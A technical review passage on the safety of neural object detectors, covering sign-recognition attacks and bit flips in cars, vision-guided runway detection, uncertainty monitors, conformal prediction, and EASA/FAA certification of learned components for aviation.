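| Keeping other users' programs off the chip | Does nothing against particle strikes | Removes the access that Rowhammer needs |
| Control over changes to training data | Prevents some mistakes | Makes poisoning harder |

A car can check the signs its camera detects against a map. If the map shows a stop sign at a junction and the camera finds none, the car can slow down anyway. If the camera reports a speed limit of 80 on a residential street, the car can ignore it. The check also helps when a parked lorry or snow hides a sign, though the map has to be up to date. Roadworks often use temporary signs that no map shows, and a car that ignored those would create a new danger.

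### How practical the danger is

Altered signs are the strongest reason for concern. The attacker needs a printer and access to the roadside, but not to the car. Both successful attacks in the commercial tests worked every time, although the researchers used public research models and didn't know the design of the system they fooled. Fake signs could be worse, because the sign memory in three of the four cars would make a brief mistake last. Attacks can also improve quickly. The number of bit flips they caused per gigabyte rose from 16 to more than 114,000 in about a year.

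However, 28 of the 30 combinations had no effect, and an attacker who doesn't know which cars will pass can't rely on the other two. Someone who wants to cause a crash at a junction could also remove or cover the stop sign, which would deceive human drivers as well. A subtle pattern has the one advantage that it may go unreported, because people can still read the sign. Most cars with sign recognition still have a driver who can read it too, but a driverless car wouldn't have that protection.

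The case that Rowhammer is an immediate danger to cars is much weaker. Sims notes that nobody has reported such an attack outside research, and the demonstrations on graphics cards all required the ability to run programs on the card. A carmaker should still turn on ECC and keep untrusted programs away from the detector, because both measures cost much less than a recall. Tests of fake signs on commercial cars at normal road speeds would be far more informative than more success rates from research models, which would add little.

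## Detecting a runway for vision-guided landing

Airliners can land automatically by following radio beams from an instrument landing system (ILS) on the ground. The equipment is expensive, and automatic landings reduce the number of aircraft an airport can handle per hour. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) explain in *LARD* that crews therefore land automatically only in bad weather. In good visibility, the pilot still has to see the runway before landing.

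A camera and an object detector could help with that step, especially if airliners one day fly with a single pilot. The detector finds the runway in the image, and other software calculates the aircraft's position from it. Saab and Mälardalen University studied such a system in a joint project. The university describes the goal as safe landing in bad weather without full support from the ILS, which would also reduce repeated landing attempts and emissions.

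### The proposed architecture

Forsberg and colleagues propose a design in which one convolutional network finds the runway and several other components check its output. Software merges the images from three kinds of camera and shrinks the result before the network analyses it. Most of the additional parts address problems that road vehicles also have.

| Part | What it does | Problem in road vehicles |
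|---|---|---|
| Visible, short-wave infrared and long-wave infrared cameras | Provide three views of the same scene | Snow, fog and heavy rain |
| Transient-fault monitor | Looks for abnormal activations in the main network | Bit flips |
| Uncertainty estimator, with its own monitor | Judges how far to trust a detection | Gaps in the training data |
| History monitor | Compares the output with earlier frames | Objects that appear or vanish for a moment |
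| Check without a neural network | Looks for the lines of the runway's edges | Mistakes that several networks may share |
| Redundant system | Covers faults that look the same to every monitor | Failure of a whole computer |

The transient-fault monitor is the network that Schorn, Guntoro and Ascheid developed for road signs. It is small enough that engineers could run three copies with little extra computation, which would protect the monitor itself from bit flips.

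A runway is a long rectangle, so from the air its two sides appear as straight lines that converge in the distance. Conventional software can search for those lines without a neural network and compare them with the network's output. This check has no close equivalent for pedestrians.

Forsberg and colleagues had built only a small part of this system and described their solution as mainly theoretical. The design therefore shows which protections might work together but provides no evidence of how reliable the combination would be. False alarms could also add up. If each of the four monitors checking the main network wrongly rejected one approach in 1,000, about four in 1,000 would end in an unnecessary second attempt.

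### The costly error changes during the approach

At a distance, the worst mistake is to take a motorway for a runway, so the detector needs high precision. Once it has found the right runway, it needs high recall for vehicles and debris there, because missing an obstacle could be catastrophic. The obstacle's exact class hardly matters at this point, since the aircraft shouldn't land whether it is a car or a fire engine.

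Forsberg and colleagues suggest training the network for each task in turn and loading the second set of weights as the aircraft nears the runway. Lowering the confidence threshold would be simpler but not enough, because a network trained to find runways hasn't learned to find debris. Reloading would also replace any weights that a bit flip had corrupted. But it adds a step that must not fail late in the approach, when an airliner at a typical landing speed of 140 knots covers 72 metres every second.

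### Estimating uncertainty

A network can give a high confidence score to an object unlike anything in its training data, so Forsberg and colleagues call the uncertainty estimator extremely important. They distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the network hasn't learned. More training data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. Haze that blurs a runway mainly causes aleatoric uncertainty, while an unfamiliar airport mainly causes epistemic uncertainty.

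In a Bayesian neural network, each weight is a probability distribution over plausible values instead of the single number used in an ordinary network. The program draws a value for every weight, runs the network on the image, and repeats this with new values. If the training data included many similar images, the results will be almost the same each time. Otherwise, the results vary because many different weights fit the training data equally well.

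Monte Carlo dropout approximates this with an ordinary network. Dropout switches off a random share of the activations at each training step, so that the network doesn't come to depend on a few of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the network several times on the same image. The table shows hypothetical confidence scores for "runway" from five runs.

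| Image | Five runs | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | 0.93, 0.95, 0.94, 0.92, 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Motorway | 0.95, 0.40, 0.88, 0.15, 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

A single run could have given the motorway a score of 0.95. The mean score of 0.62 would still pass a threshold of 0.5, but the large spread in scores shows that the detection is unreliable.

Forsberg and colleagues cite a comparison by Henne and others in which every uncertainty method did better than the network's ordinary confidence scores, but no method was best overall. Those that need only one run rejected more wrong predictions but also more correct ones.

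Running the detector twenty times takes about half a second if each image takes 25.5 milliseconds, as it did for YOLOv5 in the road-vehicle example. The aircraft flies 37 metres in that time. This delay is acceptable several kilometres from the runway but less so just above it. Agreement between runs also doesn't prove that the answer is right, as the stop-sign tests with five detectors showed.

### What infrared cameras add in fog

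An earlier master's thesis at Saab suggests that infrared cameras help in some kinds of fog but not in others. In *Investigation of IR transmittance in different weather conditions*, Corné and Helander Sjöblom (2019) simulated how radiation passes through the atmosphere and calculated how far away an infrared camera could detect a temperature difference of 2 degrees.

| Visibility to the eye | Long-wave infrared, radiation fog | Long-wave infrared, advection fog |
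|---|---|---|
| 550 m | 2,100 m | 580 m |
| 350 m | 1,300 m | 370 m |
| 200 m | 780 m | 210 m |
| 50 m | 190 m | 54 m |

Radiation fog forms when the ground cools, often overnight. In the simulation, its droplets have radii of 1 to 10 micrometres. Advection fog forms when moist air drifts over a colder surface. Its droplets vary much more in size, and many are large enough to scatter long-wave infrared strongly.

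The type of fog could decide whether an aircraft can land. On a standard 3-degree approach, an aircraft 30 metres above the ground has about 573 metres to go along its path. With a visibility of 350 metres, a long-wave camera could detect the runway from there in radiation fog but not in advection fog. This assumes a temperature difference of 2 degrees, which is generous, since the thesis estimates a difference of only 0.9 degrees between asphalt and grass on a foggy January day. But the camera's calculated sensitivity at that height in radiation fog was 0.17 degrees, so it should still be able to distinguish them.

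In Corné and Helander Sjöblom's simulation, radiation fog blocked almost everything at wavelengths shorter than long-wave infrared, so the short-wave camera would add little there. They consider it more useful in darkness. In dense advection fog, the three proposed cameras would probably all fail at about the same distance. In rain, infrared had no obvious advantage at any wavelength, and they didn't study snowfall. They suggest imaging radar for the conditions in which infrared fails, although its images are less detailed. The simulation calculated what the fog would let through to an idealised camera, not how well a detector would use the resulting image.

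### Which training images matter

Recording landings is expensive, and staging obstacles such as a fire engine on the runway is unsafe. In *Curating Datasets for Visual Runway Detection*, Lindén, Tagebrand and colleagues (2021) therefore created images in the flight simulator X-Plane. They placed the simulated aircraft using positions that airliners broadcast during real approaches to Lisbon. They compared three ways of choosing camera positions from these data and found only small differences in accuracy. The methods with the widest spread of positions at a given distance did slightly better at that distance.

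The main training sets had 8,000 images each, all showing Lisbon at 2 p.m. with no clouds and with the aircraft level and aligned with the runway. The researchers then changed one parameter at a time and tested Faster R-CNN on the new images.

| Parameter | Values tested | Effect on AP |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 6:30 to 19:00 | Moderate, mainly at a distance |
| Clouds | Six levels | Moderate, mainly at a distance |
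| Roll, pitch and yaw | Up to 7, 10 and 20 degrees | Moderate, mainly close to the runway |
| Airport | Paris-Orly, Hamad in Qatar | Very large |

Accuracy dropped sharply at Orly, and at Hamad it fell to a fraction of the Lisbon score. The network had been trained on only one airport, so it had probably learned what Lisbon's surroundings look like as well as what a runway looks like. A new airport also changes the terrain, buildings and markings at once, whereas each of the other tests changed one condition.

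Lindén and colleagues conclude that airport location is the most critical parameter to vary, but this applies only to the conditions they tested. The study did not cover night or fog, and they had to drop rain because the simulator didn't draw it correctly.

They also tested whether training a detector on synthetic images and then on real ones improves it. The real runway images came from ten videos of landings at Skavsta in Sweden. In a third version, a generative adversarial network made the synthetic images look more realistic. The table shows the average AP.

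| Real images | Real only | Synthetic, then real | Translated synthetic, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runways | 78.5 | 79.5 | not tested |
| Cars, Cityscapes | 45.4 | 47.2 | 46.2 |
| Cars, KITTI | 63.0 | 63.4 | 63.6 |

Synthetic pre-training produced a statistically significant gain for cars but not for runways, so the paper's conclusion that synthetic data always improve performance is too strong. Image translation gave no clear further benefit for cars, and some of the translated images showed cars blending into the pavement. The researchers did not try translation on runways because they had too few suitable images.

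All ten videos show the same airport, so the detector was always tested on a runway it had already seen in training. Similar overlap between training and test data makes scores on driving datasets too high. Lindén and colleagues suspected that synthetic images would help more at an unfamiliar airport.

### Synthetic night images

Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with Airbus in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*. They trained Faster R-CNN on 1,000 real daytime images from 19 US airports, on 10,000 synthetic X-Plane images from 199 airports, or on both. They tested it on 400 real images, 200 taken by day and 200 by night, from eight airports that were not in any training set. For the results in the table, half the synthetic images were night scenes.

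| Training images | AP by day | AP by night |
|---|---|---|
| Real, day only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic, day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both, mixed at random | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both, with domain adaptation | 67.5 | 43.8 |

Domain adaptation here means adding a term to the training loss that pushes the network to represent real and synthetic runways similarly. It raised the scores by less than a point, which could easily be chance with 200 test images.

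Combining real and synthetic images raised the daytime score by eight to nine points, a far larger gain than at Skavsta. This supports what Lindén and colleagues suspected, although the studies also differ in the number of images and the training method. Adding real daytime images to the synthetic ones barely helped at night.

A detector trained only on real daytime images lost nearly three-quarters of its score at night, so lighting can matter as much as location. At night, lights outline the runway's shape, but the colours and textures of the daytime scene disappear. Chigot and colleagues didn't report how a detector trained only on synthetic daytime images performs at night, so some of the improvement may come from the larger number of airports rather than the night images.

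### Artificial weather

In *Image Synthesisation and Data Augmentation for Safe Object Detection in Aircraft Auto-landing System* (2021), Vidimlic, Levin and colleagues tried the weather software from road-vehicle research on airport images. They used frames from flights over an airport and free photographs from other sources, and pasted extra vehicles, aircraft and people into some of them. They trained Faster R-CNN on ordinary images, tested it with artificial fog, rain, snow, clouds, blur and changes of light, and then trained it further with similar effects. The table shows the AP.

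| Object | Ordinary test | Altered test | Altered test after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | 69.0 | 56.5 | 67.7 |
| Aircraft | 58.8 | 42.7 | 55.7 |
| Vehicle | 38.4 | 24.3 | 43.3 |
| Helicopter | 42.5 | 17.1 | 40.6 |
| Person | 54.9 | 20.3 | 31.5 |
| All classes | 50.3 | 32.2 | 47.7 |

The overall score does not show how much the results differed between types of object. Detection of runways, which are large, fell the least and recovered almost completely, while detection of people fell the most and recovered less than half of the drop. The detector would therefore be weakest on some of the objects that matter most late in the approach, when missing an obstacle is the serious error. The researchers had also shrunk all images to 600 × 400 pixels, which probably made some small objects impossible to detect.

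The recovery shows that the network can learn to cope with these particular effects. But the same software altered both the training and the test images, which the road benchmark by Michaelis and colleagues forbids. The altered test set was also about twice as large as the ordinary one and apparently included the ordinary images. If so, the loss on the altered images alone was greater than the loss in the table. Neither this study nor Chigot and colleagues' reports a separate score for real fog, rain or snow. Synthetic snow was a poor guide to real snow on the road, and there is no reason to expect it to be a better guide at an airport.

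### A public dataset of runways

Ducoffe and colleagues released LARD because companies that develop runway detectors keep their images private. They first defined a landing cone, the set of positions and angles that an aircraft can have during a normal approach. It extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres) before the aiming point on the runway, at a vertical angle of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees. They then used Google Earth Studio to create images from inside the cone.

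The training set contains 14,433 synthetic images of 32 runways at 16 airports. The synthetic test images show 79 other runways at 40 airports, so a detector can't succeed by memorizing locations. The original release had only 103 real frames, taken from videos of landings. Chigot and colleagues report 1,800, probably for a later version. Every image is supposed to show the whole runway in clear daylight.

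A program calculates where the runway's four corners appear in each synthetic image from their known coordinates. This avoids most of the human labelling errors found in driving datasets, but labels can still be missing. Only one runway is labelled in each image, even if another is visible from outside its own landing cone.

Some of the images also don't match the specification. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, checked 12,212 of the training images and found that only 64% were inside the landing cone. They removed the rest before training.

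### Boxes that contain the whole runway

A vision-guided landing system usually works in three steps. It detects the runway and crops the image around it, finds the runway's corners in the crop, and calculates the aircraft's position from them. If the crop is slightly too small, it leaves out some of the corners. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) write in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* that the position becomes unreliable with fewer than three corners.

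A detector can score well on the usual accuracy measure even when its boxes cut off part of the runway. Zouzou and colleagues trained YOLOv5 on LARD and measured a mean average precision of 96.9%. When they counted a box as correct only if it also contained the entire runway, the score fell to 0.8%. Nearly every box cut off part of the runway, often by only a few pixels.

Their remedy is conformal prediction, which uses a detector's past errors to decide how much larger its boxes should be. Engineers run the detector on a calibration set, images with known answers that it didn't see in training. For each side of the box, they record how far it would have to move outwards to reach the edge of the real runway. They then choose an acceptable failure rate α and divide it among the four sides. The margin for each side is the value in position

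⌈(1 − α/4)(n + 1)⌉

when the n recorded distances are sorted from smallest to largest. The brackets mean rounding up. With an α of 0.3 and 400 calibration images, this is the 371st value. If it is 9 pixels for the left side, the system moves the left side of every new box outwards by 9 pixels. The enlarged box then contains the whole runway with a probability of at least 1 − α, or 70%.

In the tests, 74% to 77% of the enlarged boxes contained the whole runway. The share exceeded 70% because dividing α by four assumes the worst case, in which no two sides fail together. The stricter score for YOLOv5 rose from 0.8% to 56.9%, while its ordinary score fell only to 92.7%. The boxes were enlarged by an average of 7 to 12 pixels per side. Conformal prediction needs no retraining and adds almost no computation, while Monte Carlo dropout needs repeated runs and doesn't guarantee how often the box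 will contain the runway.

The guarantee applies only if the new images resemble the calibration images, so margins calculated in clear daylight come with no guarantee in fog. It covers only the size of the box around a runway that the detector has found, not missed runways. It also holds only on average over many images, so the margin may still be too small in every frame of an approach to a particular airport.

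A 30% failure rate is far too high for landing, and a lower one requires more data. The position in the formula can't be higher than n, the number of calibration images, so n must be at least 4/α − 1. For a failure rate of 0.1%, that is 3,999 images, more than LARD's whole test set. Lowering the failure rate would also widen the margins, and the corner-finding step is less accurate when the box is much too large.

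### Monitors during the approach

Dario and colleagues sort monitors by what they check. One uses satellite positioning and motion sensors to compare the aircraft's position and angles with the landing cone. Another checks whether the image looks unusual, based on its brightness, colour saturation, entropy and number of edges. The last examines values near the end of the detector and raises an alarm if they fall outside the ranges recorded for correct detections. This last monitor resembles the activation limits developed for road vehicles, but it rejects the image instead of correcting the unusual value.

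The monitors run one after another, and the tests use artificial fog, blur, noise and brightness changes. Fog is outside the system's operational design domain, but the first monitor can't detect it because LARD contains no weather data. The other two have to detect it from the image or from the network's response.

The image check could raise many false alarms. If the normal range for each of its four properties excludes the most extreme 1% of training images, and the properties vary independently, 3.9% of normal images (1 − 0.99⁴) will fail at least one test. At 30 frames per second, that is more than one false alarm a second, so the system would have to wait for several alarms in a row before abandoning an approach.

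*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), an aviation method for finding faulty satellite signals. A satellite receiver calculates its position from more signals than it needs and checks how well each signal fits that position. In the landing system, the network predicts points on the runway and estimates its own error for each one, and the monitor rejects the output if the points don't fit together. This check should work well when one corner is wrong, but it may not help if the network has found all the corners of the wrong runway, because those would also fit together.

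### What carried over from cars

Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5, first trained on everyday photographs, learned to find runways with few changes. Software for adding fog and snow also works on airport images. Checking a network with separate monitors carried over too, but the monitors' thresholds did not, because they depend on normal images from the new task.

The data did not carry over from driving, because driving datasets contain no approaches to runways. Chigot and colleagues had fewer training images than a carmaker can collect in an afternoon. Simulators fill part of the gap more easily than they do for roads, because six numbers describe an aircraft's position and angles relative to a runway, while a street full of pedestrians can't be described so compactly.

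A landing system also has to detect its target from much farther away than a car does. In a camera with the same focal length as KITTI's, a runway 45 metres wide and 3 kilometres long would appear about 6 pixels wide and 14 high from 3 nautical miles away. A pedestrian 31 metres away appears 40 pixels high in the same camera. The landing system therefore needs much sharper images, which take longer to process. It also has to recognise the same runway about 75 seconds later, when the runway fills much of the frame.

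Small errors in a box also matter more in landing than in driving. A car can brake for a pedestrian even if the box cuts off a foot, but a missing runway corner can make the aircraft's calculated position wrong. When a detection is doubtful, a car can slow down and stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying. If a monitor raises an alarm early enough, the crew can climb away and try again. An alarm in the last few seconds leaves much less room for that, so a late false alarm is more dangerous in an aircraft than in a slow-moving car.

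## Certifying a learned detector for aircraft

Before an airline can use a runway detector, the manufacturer has to convince a regulator that the detector is safe. The regulator is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. Both protect a very high standard of safety. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) puts the fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights, which means that someone who took one flight a day would on average fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

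### Why software assurance doesn't fit trained weights

Developers of airborne software normally follow a standard called DO-178C. They write down what the software must do, refine the requirements until a programmer can turn them into code, and test the code against them. The process is stricter the more serious the effects of a failure could be, with levels running from A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous) and C (major) to D (minor).

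EASA explains in its concept paper on machine learning (2024) that safety assessments treat only hardware as subject to random failure. Regulators don't ask for a failure rate for software, and rely instead on a disciplined development process to make serious errors sufficiently unlikely.

That works if people can connect the code to its purpose. A reviewer can check a line that triggers a warning when the landing gear is up below 500 feet, because the requirement it serves is obvious. But nobody can say which requirement a single weight in a detector serves. *Final Report AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), a joint study by aircraft makers, the FAA and NASA, identifies the lack of explicitly specified behaviour as a main reason machine learning needs new methods.

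Code coverage, the share of the program that the tests have run, also loses its value for a learned detector. A convolution is a short loop that multiplies and adds, so processing a single image may run nearly all of the detector's code. The tests could reach 100% coverage without showing whether the detector can find a runway at dusk. DO-178C still suits the program that does the multiplications, but meeting it can't show that the weights are right.

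### The W-shaped process

In 2020, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight software, proposed a process called learning assurance to fill this gap. Their example was a visual landing system. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) restates the process and corrects some details.

Engineers usually draw software development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and tests going up the right. The new process is drawn as a W because the team verifies the network twice, once after training it and again after converting it for the aircraft's computer. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

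| Step | What the developers do | Example for a runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Define the operating conditions and the necessary performance | Daylight, from 5.6 kilometres to 150 metres away |
| Data management | Collect, label and check three separate datasets | No airport appears in two sets |
| Learning process management | Choose the candidate networks, training method, metrics and computers | Count missed runways separately from false ones |
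| Model training | Train candidates and compare them on the validation set | Keep the best of 20 versions |
| Learning process verification | Measure the chosen network on the test set | Study every missed runway |
| Model implementation | Convert the network for the aircraft's computer | Change the weights to fixed-point numbers |
| Inference model verification and integration | Test the converted network on that computer | Check accuracy and running time again |
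| Independent data and learning verification | Confirm that the data were suitable and correctly used | Show that the test images cover the operating conditions |
| Requirements verification | Test the complete system | Fly approaches with the real cameras |

Cima and colleagues stress that developers should not use the test set to choose between candidates. Suppose 20 versions of a detector all have a true error rate of 5%, and the team tests each on 400 images. If their mistakes are independent, the best version will have a measured error rate of about 3% by luck alone. EASA warns that returning to training after a poor test result may make the test set unusable, so the team would need a new one.

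### What it asks of the data

The test set must not share any data with the training and validation sets. EASA would prefer it to come from real flights, with synthetic images for conditions that are hard to record. Developers must be able to trace each image to its source and repeat every change made to it. They must also check the labels and show that the data are complete and representative.

One way to check completeness is to divide each operating condition into intervals and count the images in every combination. Six conditions, such as distance, angle and time of day, with ten intervals each give a million combinations. The 14,433 training images in the LARD runway dataset would leave more than 98% of those combinations empty.

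For the performance tests, EASA asks for coverage of all pairs of conditions, which is far more practical than testing every combination of all of them. Six conditions with ten values each form 15 pairs with 100 combinations each, or 1,500 in total. But a detector could pass every pair and still fail when haze, low sun and a wet runway occur together.

Some conditions can't be divided into intervals. EASA's example is image backgrounds, which nobody could list completely. This is a serious limitation for runway detection, because changing the airport degraded Lindén and colleagues' detector more than any other change they tested.

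### What it asks of training and verification

The developers have to record the network's design, the training settings and the results, and show that they can reproduce the training. EASA doesn't accept systems that continue to learn in service. Redman and colleagues expected the first networks used in commercial aviation to have fixed weights.

Verification includes small disturbances such as sensor noise, difficult conditions such as snow and fog, images from outside the intended conditions, and adversarial inputs. EASA also asks for a limit on how much worse the network could perform in service than in development. One formula from statistical learning theory is

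gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N].

Here N is the number of training images, d measures the complexity of the network type, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. With a d of one million, which is probably low for a modern detector, 100 million training images would guarantee only that the error rate in service is within 23 percentage points of the rate in training. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for large networks.

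A separate test set gives a tighter limit on the true error rate, using a standard formula that doesn't depend on the network's complexity. With 10,000 independent test images, the true error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one, with 95% confidence. But successive frames of one approach aren't independent, so 10,000 frames from 50 landings would give a much looser limit.

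Converting the network can also change its behaviour, in which case the team has to return to the learning stage and verify the change there. The choice of chip matters too, because EASA's existing hardware guidance doesn't account for interference between parts of a graphics processor or for the processor's unpredictable timing.

The W-shaped process makes mistakes in data and testing easier to find, but following it doesn't make a detector accurate. EASA described the 2020 work as based on certain assumptions and one use case. Daedalean reports that a 2022 FAA research project included flight tests of the company's landing system and examined whether the process could also meet the FAA's intent.

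### Rules and standards

EASA's non-binding concept paper covers systems that assist people (level 1) and those that share tasks with them under human oversight (level 2). EASA will initially reject learned components that contain level A or B items, because it has little experience with such components and some methods for showing compliance don't exist yet. This would exclude a runway detector whose undetected error could cause a crash, but one that only gives the pilot an extra cue might be acceptable.

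In November 2025, EASA published its first formal regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, for consultation until February 2026. It turns the concept paper's ideas into general specifications, which EASA planned to apply to individual areas of aviation in a second proposal. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* presents EU-funded research into the hardest parts of the W-shaped process.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing an industry standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It grew out of SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which reviewed why existing standards can't be reliably used for AI. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. At an FAA meeting that August, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) said they aimed to publish the standard in June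 2026. EUROCAE has scheduled the supporting information for June 2027, so companies may have to apply the standard for some time without it.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles instead of a detailed list of objectives. It separates systems that have finished learning from those that learn in service, and proposes to start with low-risk uses and work within existing aviation rules where possible. Like EASA, the FAA plans to rely on industry standards for much of the detail.

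### Three billion hours

For a catastrophic failure, aviation rules generally require a rate below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion hours. Testing alone can't show that. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, this chance must be at most 5%, which gives

T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ.

| Worst effect | Highest rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 aircraft flying without pause |
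|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340 years |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 12.5 days |

One failure during the test would raise the first figure to about 540 years. Retraining the network would normally mean restarting the test, since the new weights could fail in different ways.

EASA excludes levels A and B, which happens to match the limits of testing. A manufacturer could demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour by flying ten aircraft continuously for 3.4 years, which is expensive but conceivable. Conventional software isn't tested for a billion hours either, but reviewers can read its logic. A detector also makes mistakes when every part works as designed, often in more than one image in 100.

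### Can monitors close the gap?

A manufacturer can combine a detector with other checks so that no single part needs a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. Suppose the detector gives a dangerously wrong answer on one approach in 1,000, and each of two monitors misses one such error in 1,000. If the two monitors fail independently, both miss a wrong answer on one approach in a billion. Demonstrating a rate of one in 1,000 takes only about 3,000 failure-free trials.

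The weakness of this calculation is that it assumes the detector and its monitors fail independently. Fog or an unfamiliar airport can make them all fail at the same time. If both monitors miss the error in 1% of the cases where the detector is wrong, the combined failure rate is one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher than the rate calculated by assuming independence.

Testing can't easily rule this out. To show that fewer than one detector error in a million gets past both monitors, the manufacturer would need about three million detector errors. At one error per 1,000 approaches, collecting them would take three billion approaches, so the original problem returns. Simulation could produce errors faster, but they would count as evidence only if they had the same causes as real ones.

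Monitors that work differently from the detector are therefore more valuable than extra neural networks. Satellite positioning doesn't depend on the camera. A conventional search for the runway's edges would still fail in fog, but it needs no training data. Redman and colleagues conclude that a monitor can keep a system adequately safe if it detects and intercepts bad outputs in time.

### Radiation at cruising altitude

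Aircraft computers are also exposed to many more neutrons than car computers. The avionics standard IEC 62396-1 uses a reference value of 6,000 neutrons per square centimetre per hour at 40,000 feet and 45 degrees latitude, about 460 times the sea-level rate of 13. The rate depends on latitude and solar activity as well as altitude.

If all the upsets in a computer come from neutrons, a raw rate of 20,000 FIT at sea level becomes about 9.2 million FIT at that altitude. The computer would have an upset about every 108 hours instead of every 50,000. A thousand aircraft each cruising ten hours a day would have 92 upsets a day between them, although most would do no harm.

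A runway detector works mainly near the ground, where the flux is close to its sea-level value unless the airport is at a high elevation. But a weight that flips during the cruise could still be wrong during the approach. In this example, the chance of at least one upset is 3.6% during four hours at altitude, compared with about one in 2.4 million during the last 75 seconds of the approach. Reloading and checking the weights just before the approach would remove most of the risk from stored errors. A detector that watches for other aircraft throughout the flight would need continuous protection.

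Designers of flight-control computers have dealt with hardware faults for decades. Lala (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, describes a 1970s computer that grouped processors and memories in threes and used hardware to vote on their results. Its designers used mathematical models and injected hardware faults to support the claim that its failure rate was below 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is too low to demonstrate in flight tests.

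### The A320 event of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots. The crew diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital. In its emergency directive, EASA described the loss of altitude as brief and limited, and said the autopilot had stayed on.

The suspected cause was one of the elevator and aileron computers, which run conventional flight-control software with no neural network. Airbus announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need, and that about 6,000 A320-family aircraft might be affected. EASA ordered airlines to fix the computers before the next normal flight. Most aircraft only needed an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours to install, but some older ones needed different hardware. By 1 December,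 Airbus said that fewer than 100 aircraft still had to be modified.

The cause is uncertain. EASA's directive called the computer malfunction a possible contributing factor. The US National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation, but the radiation explanation came from Airbus's analysis. Some space-weather researchers, including Clive Dyer of the University of Surrey, pointed out that solar radiation had not been unusually strong that day and thought a cosmic ray from outside the solar system was more likely. The difference matters because airlines can respond to a solar storm warning, whereas cosmic rays are always present.

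The remedy, going back to older software, doesn't reduce the number of particles that hit a chip. If Airbus is right, the newer version must therefore have been worse at containing their effects. For the same reason, a manufacturer that updates a detector would have to repeat its fault-injection tests as well as its accuracy tests.

### What cars can learn from aviation

Lala, who spent 25 years designing fault-tolerant computers at Draper Laboratory, argues that self-driving cars should aim to be as safe as airliners. He calculates from US road deaths in 2016 that the rate was about 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per vehicle hour. If control systems made driving 100 times as safe, 378 people would still die each year. He thinks the public would not accept those deaths just because the total had fallen.

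Reducing the rate by a factor of 1,000 would bring it to 0.5 FIT, one-twentieth of the strictest ISO 26262 limit for random hardware failures. Lala's figure also covers every other kind of control-system failure.

His main example of what to avoid is MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX software that pushed the nose down when a sensor reported too steep an angle to the airflow. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. When that sensor was wrong, the software could move the tail surface for 9.3 seconds and then again five seconds later, repeating this until the pilots switched it off. Two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's revised version uses both sensors and limits how far MCAS can push. MCAS had no learned parts either, which shows that a predictable program can be just as dangerous as a learned one when it acts on bad data without checking it.

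Lala recommends designing cars so that no single fault can disable the control system. He accepts that a car needs less redundancy than an aircraft because it only has to keep working until it reaches a safe place. He also asks why carmakers are adopting machine learning when aviation considers itself unready for it. Seven years later, EASA has opened a path for less critical uses, but his point still holds for levels A and B.

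Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, also recommend transferring knowledge from aerospace to cars. They reviewed research on verifying machine learning, held workshops with Swedish automotive experts and surveyed engineers. They conclude that ISO 26262 largely conflicts with the nature of deep networks, for much the same reasons as DO-178C does. They favour testing in simulation and a "safety cage", a monitor around the network that keeps its output within safe limits. These recommendations rest mostly on expert opinion, and the study didn't test whether aviation methods make a car's detector safer.

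### What aircraft can learn from cars

Experience with road vehicles can also help aviation, especially uncrewed aircraft, which often carry small computers and use cameras to avoid obstacles. In *Lessons Learned from the NIST Automated Vehicle Program*, Vassilev (2024) proposes studying how a detector's uncertainty changes with speed and distance. In his road example, a version of YOLOv3 that estimates the uncertainty of its boxes at first fails to separate a car from a truck. Closer up, it detects both but labels the truck a car and a bush a person. At short range and low speed, it recognises more objects correctly and the uncertainty around the nearest ones shrinks.

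An uncrewed aircraft could use such estimates to slow down before its detections become too uncertain. A multicopter can stop and hover, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so it would need to turn away earlier.

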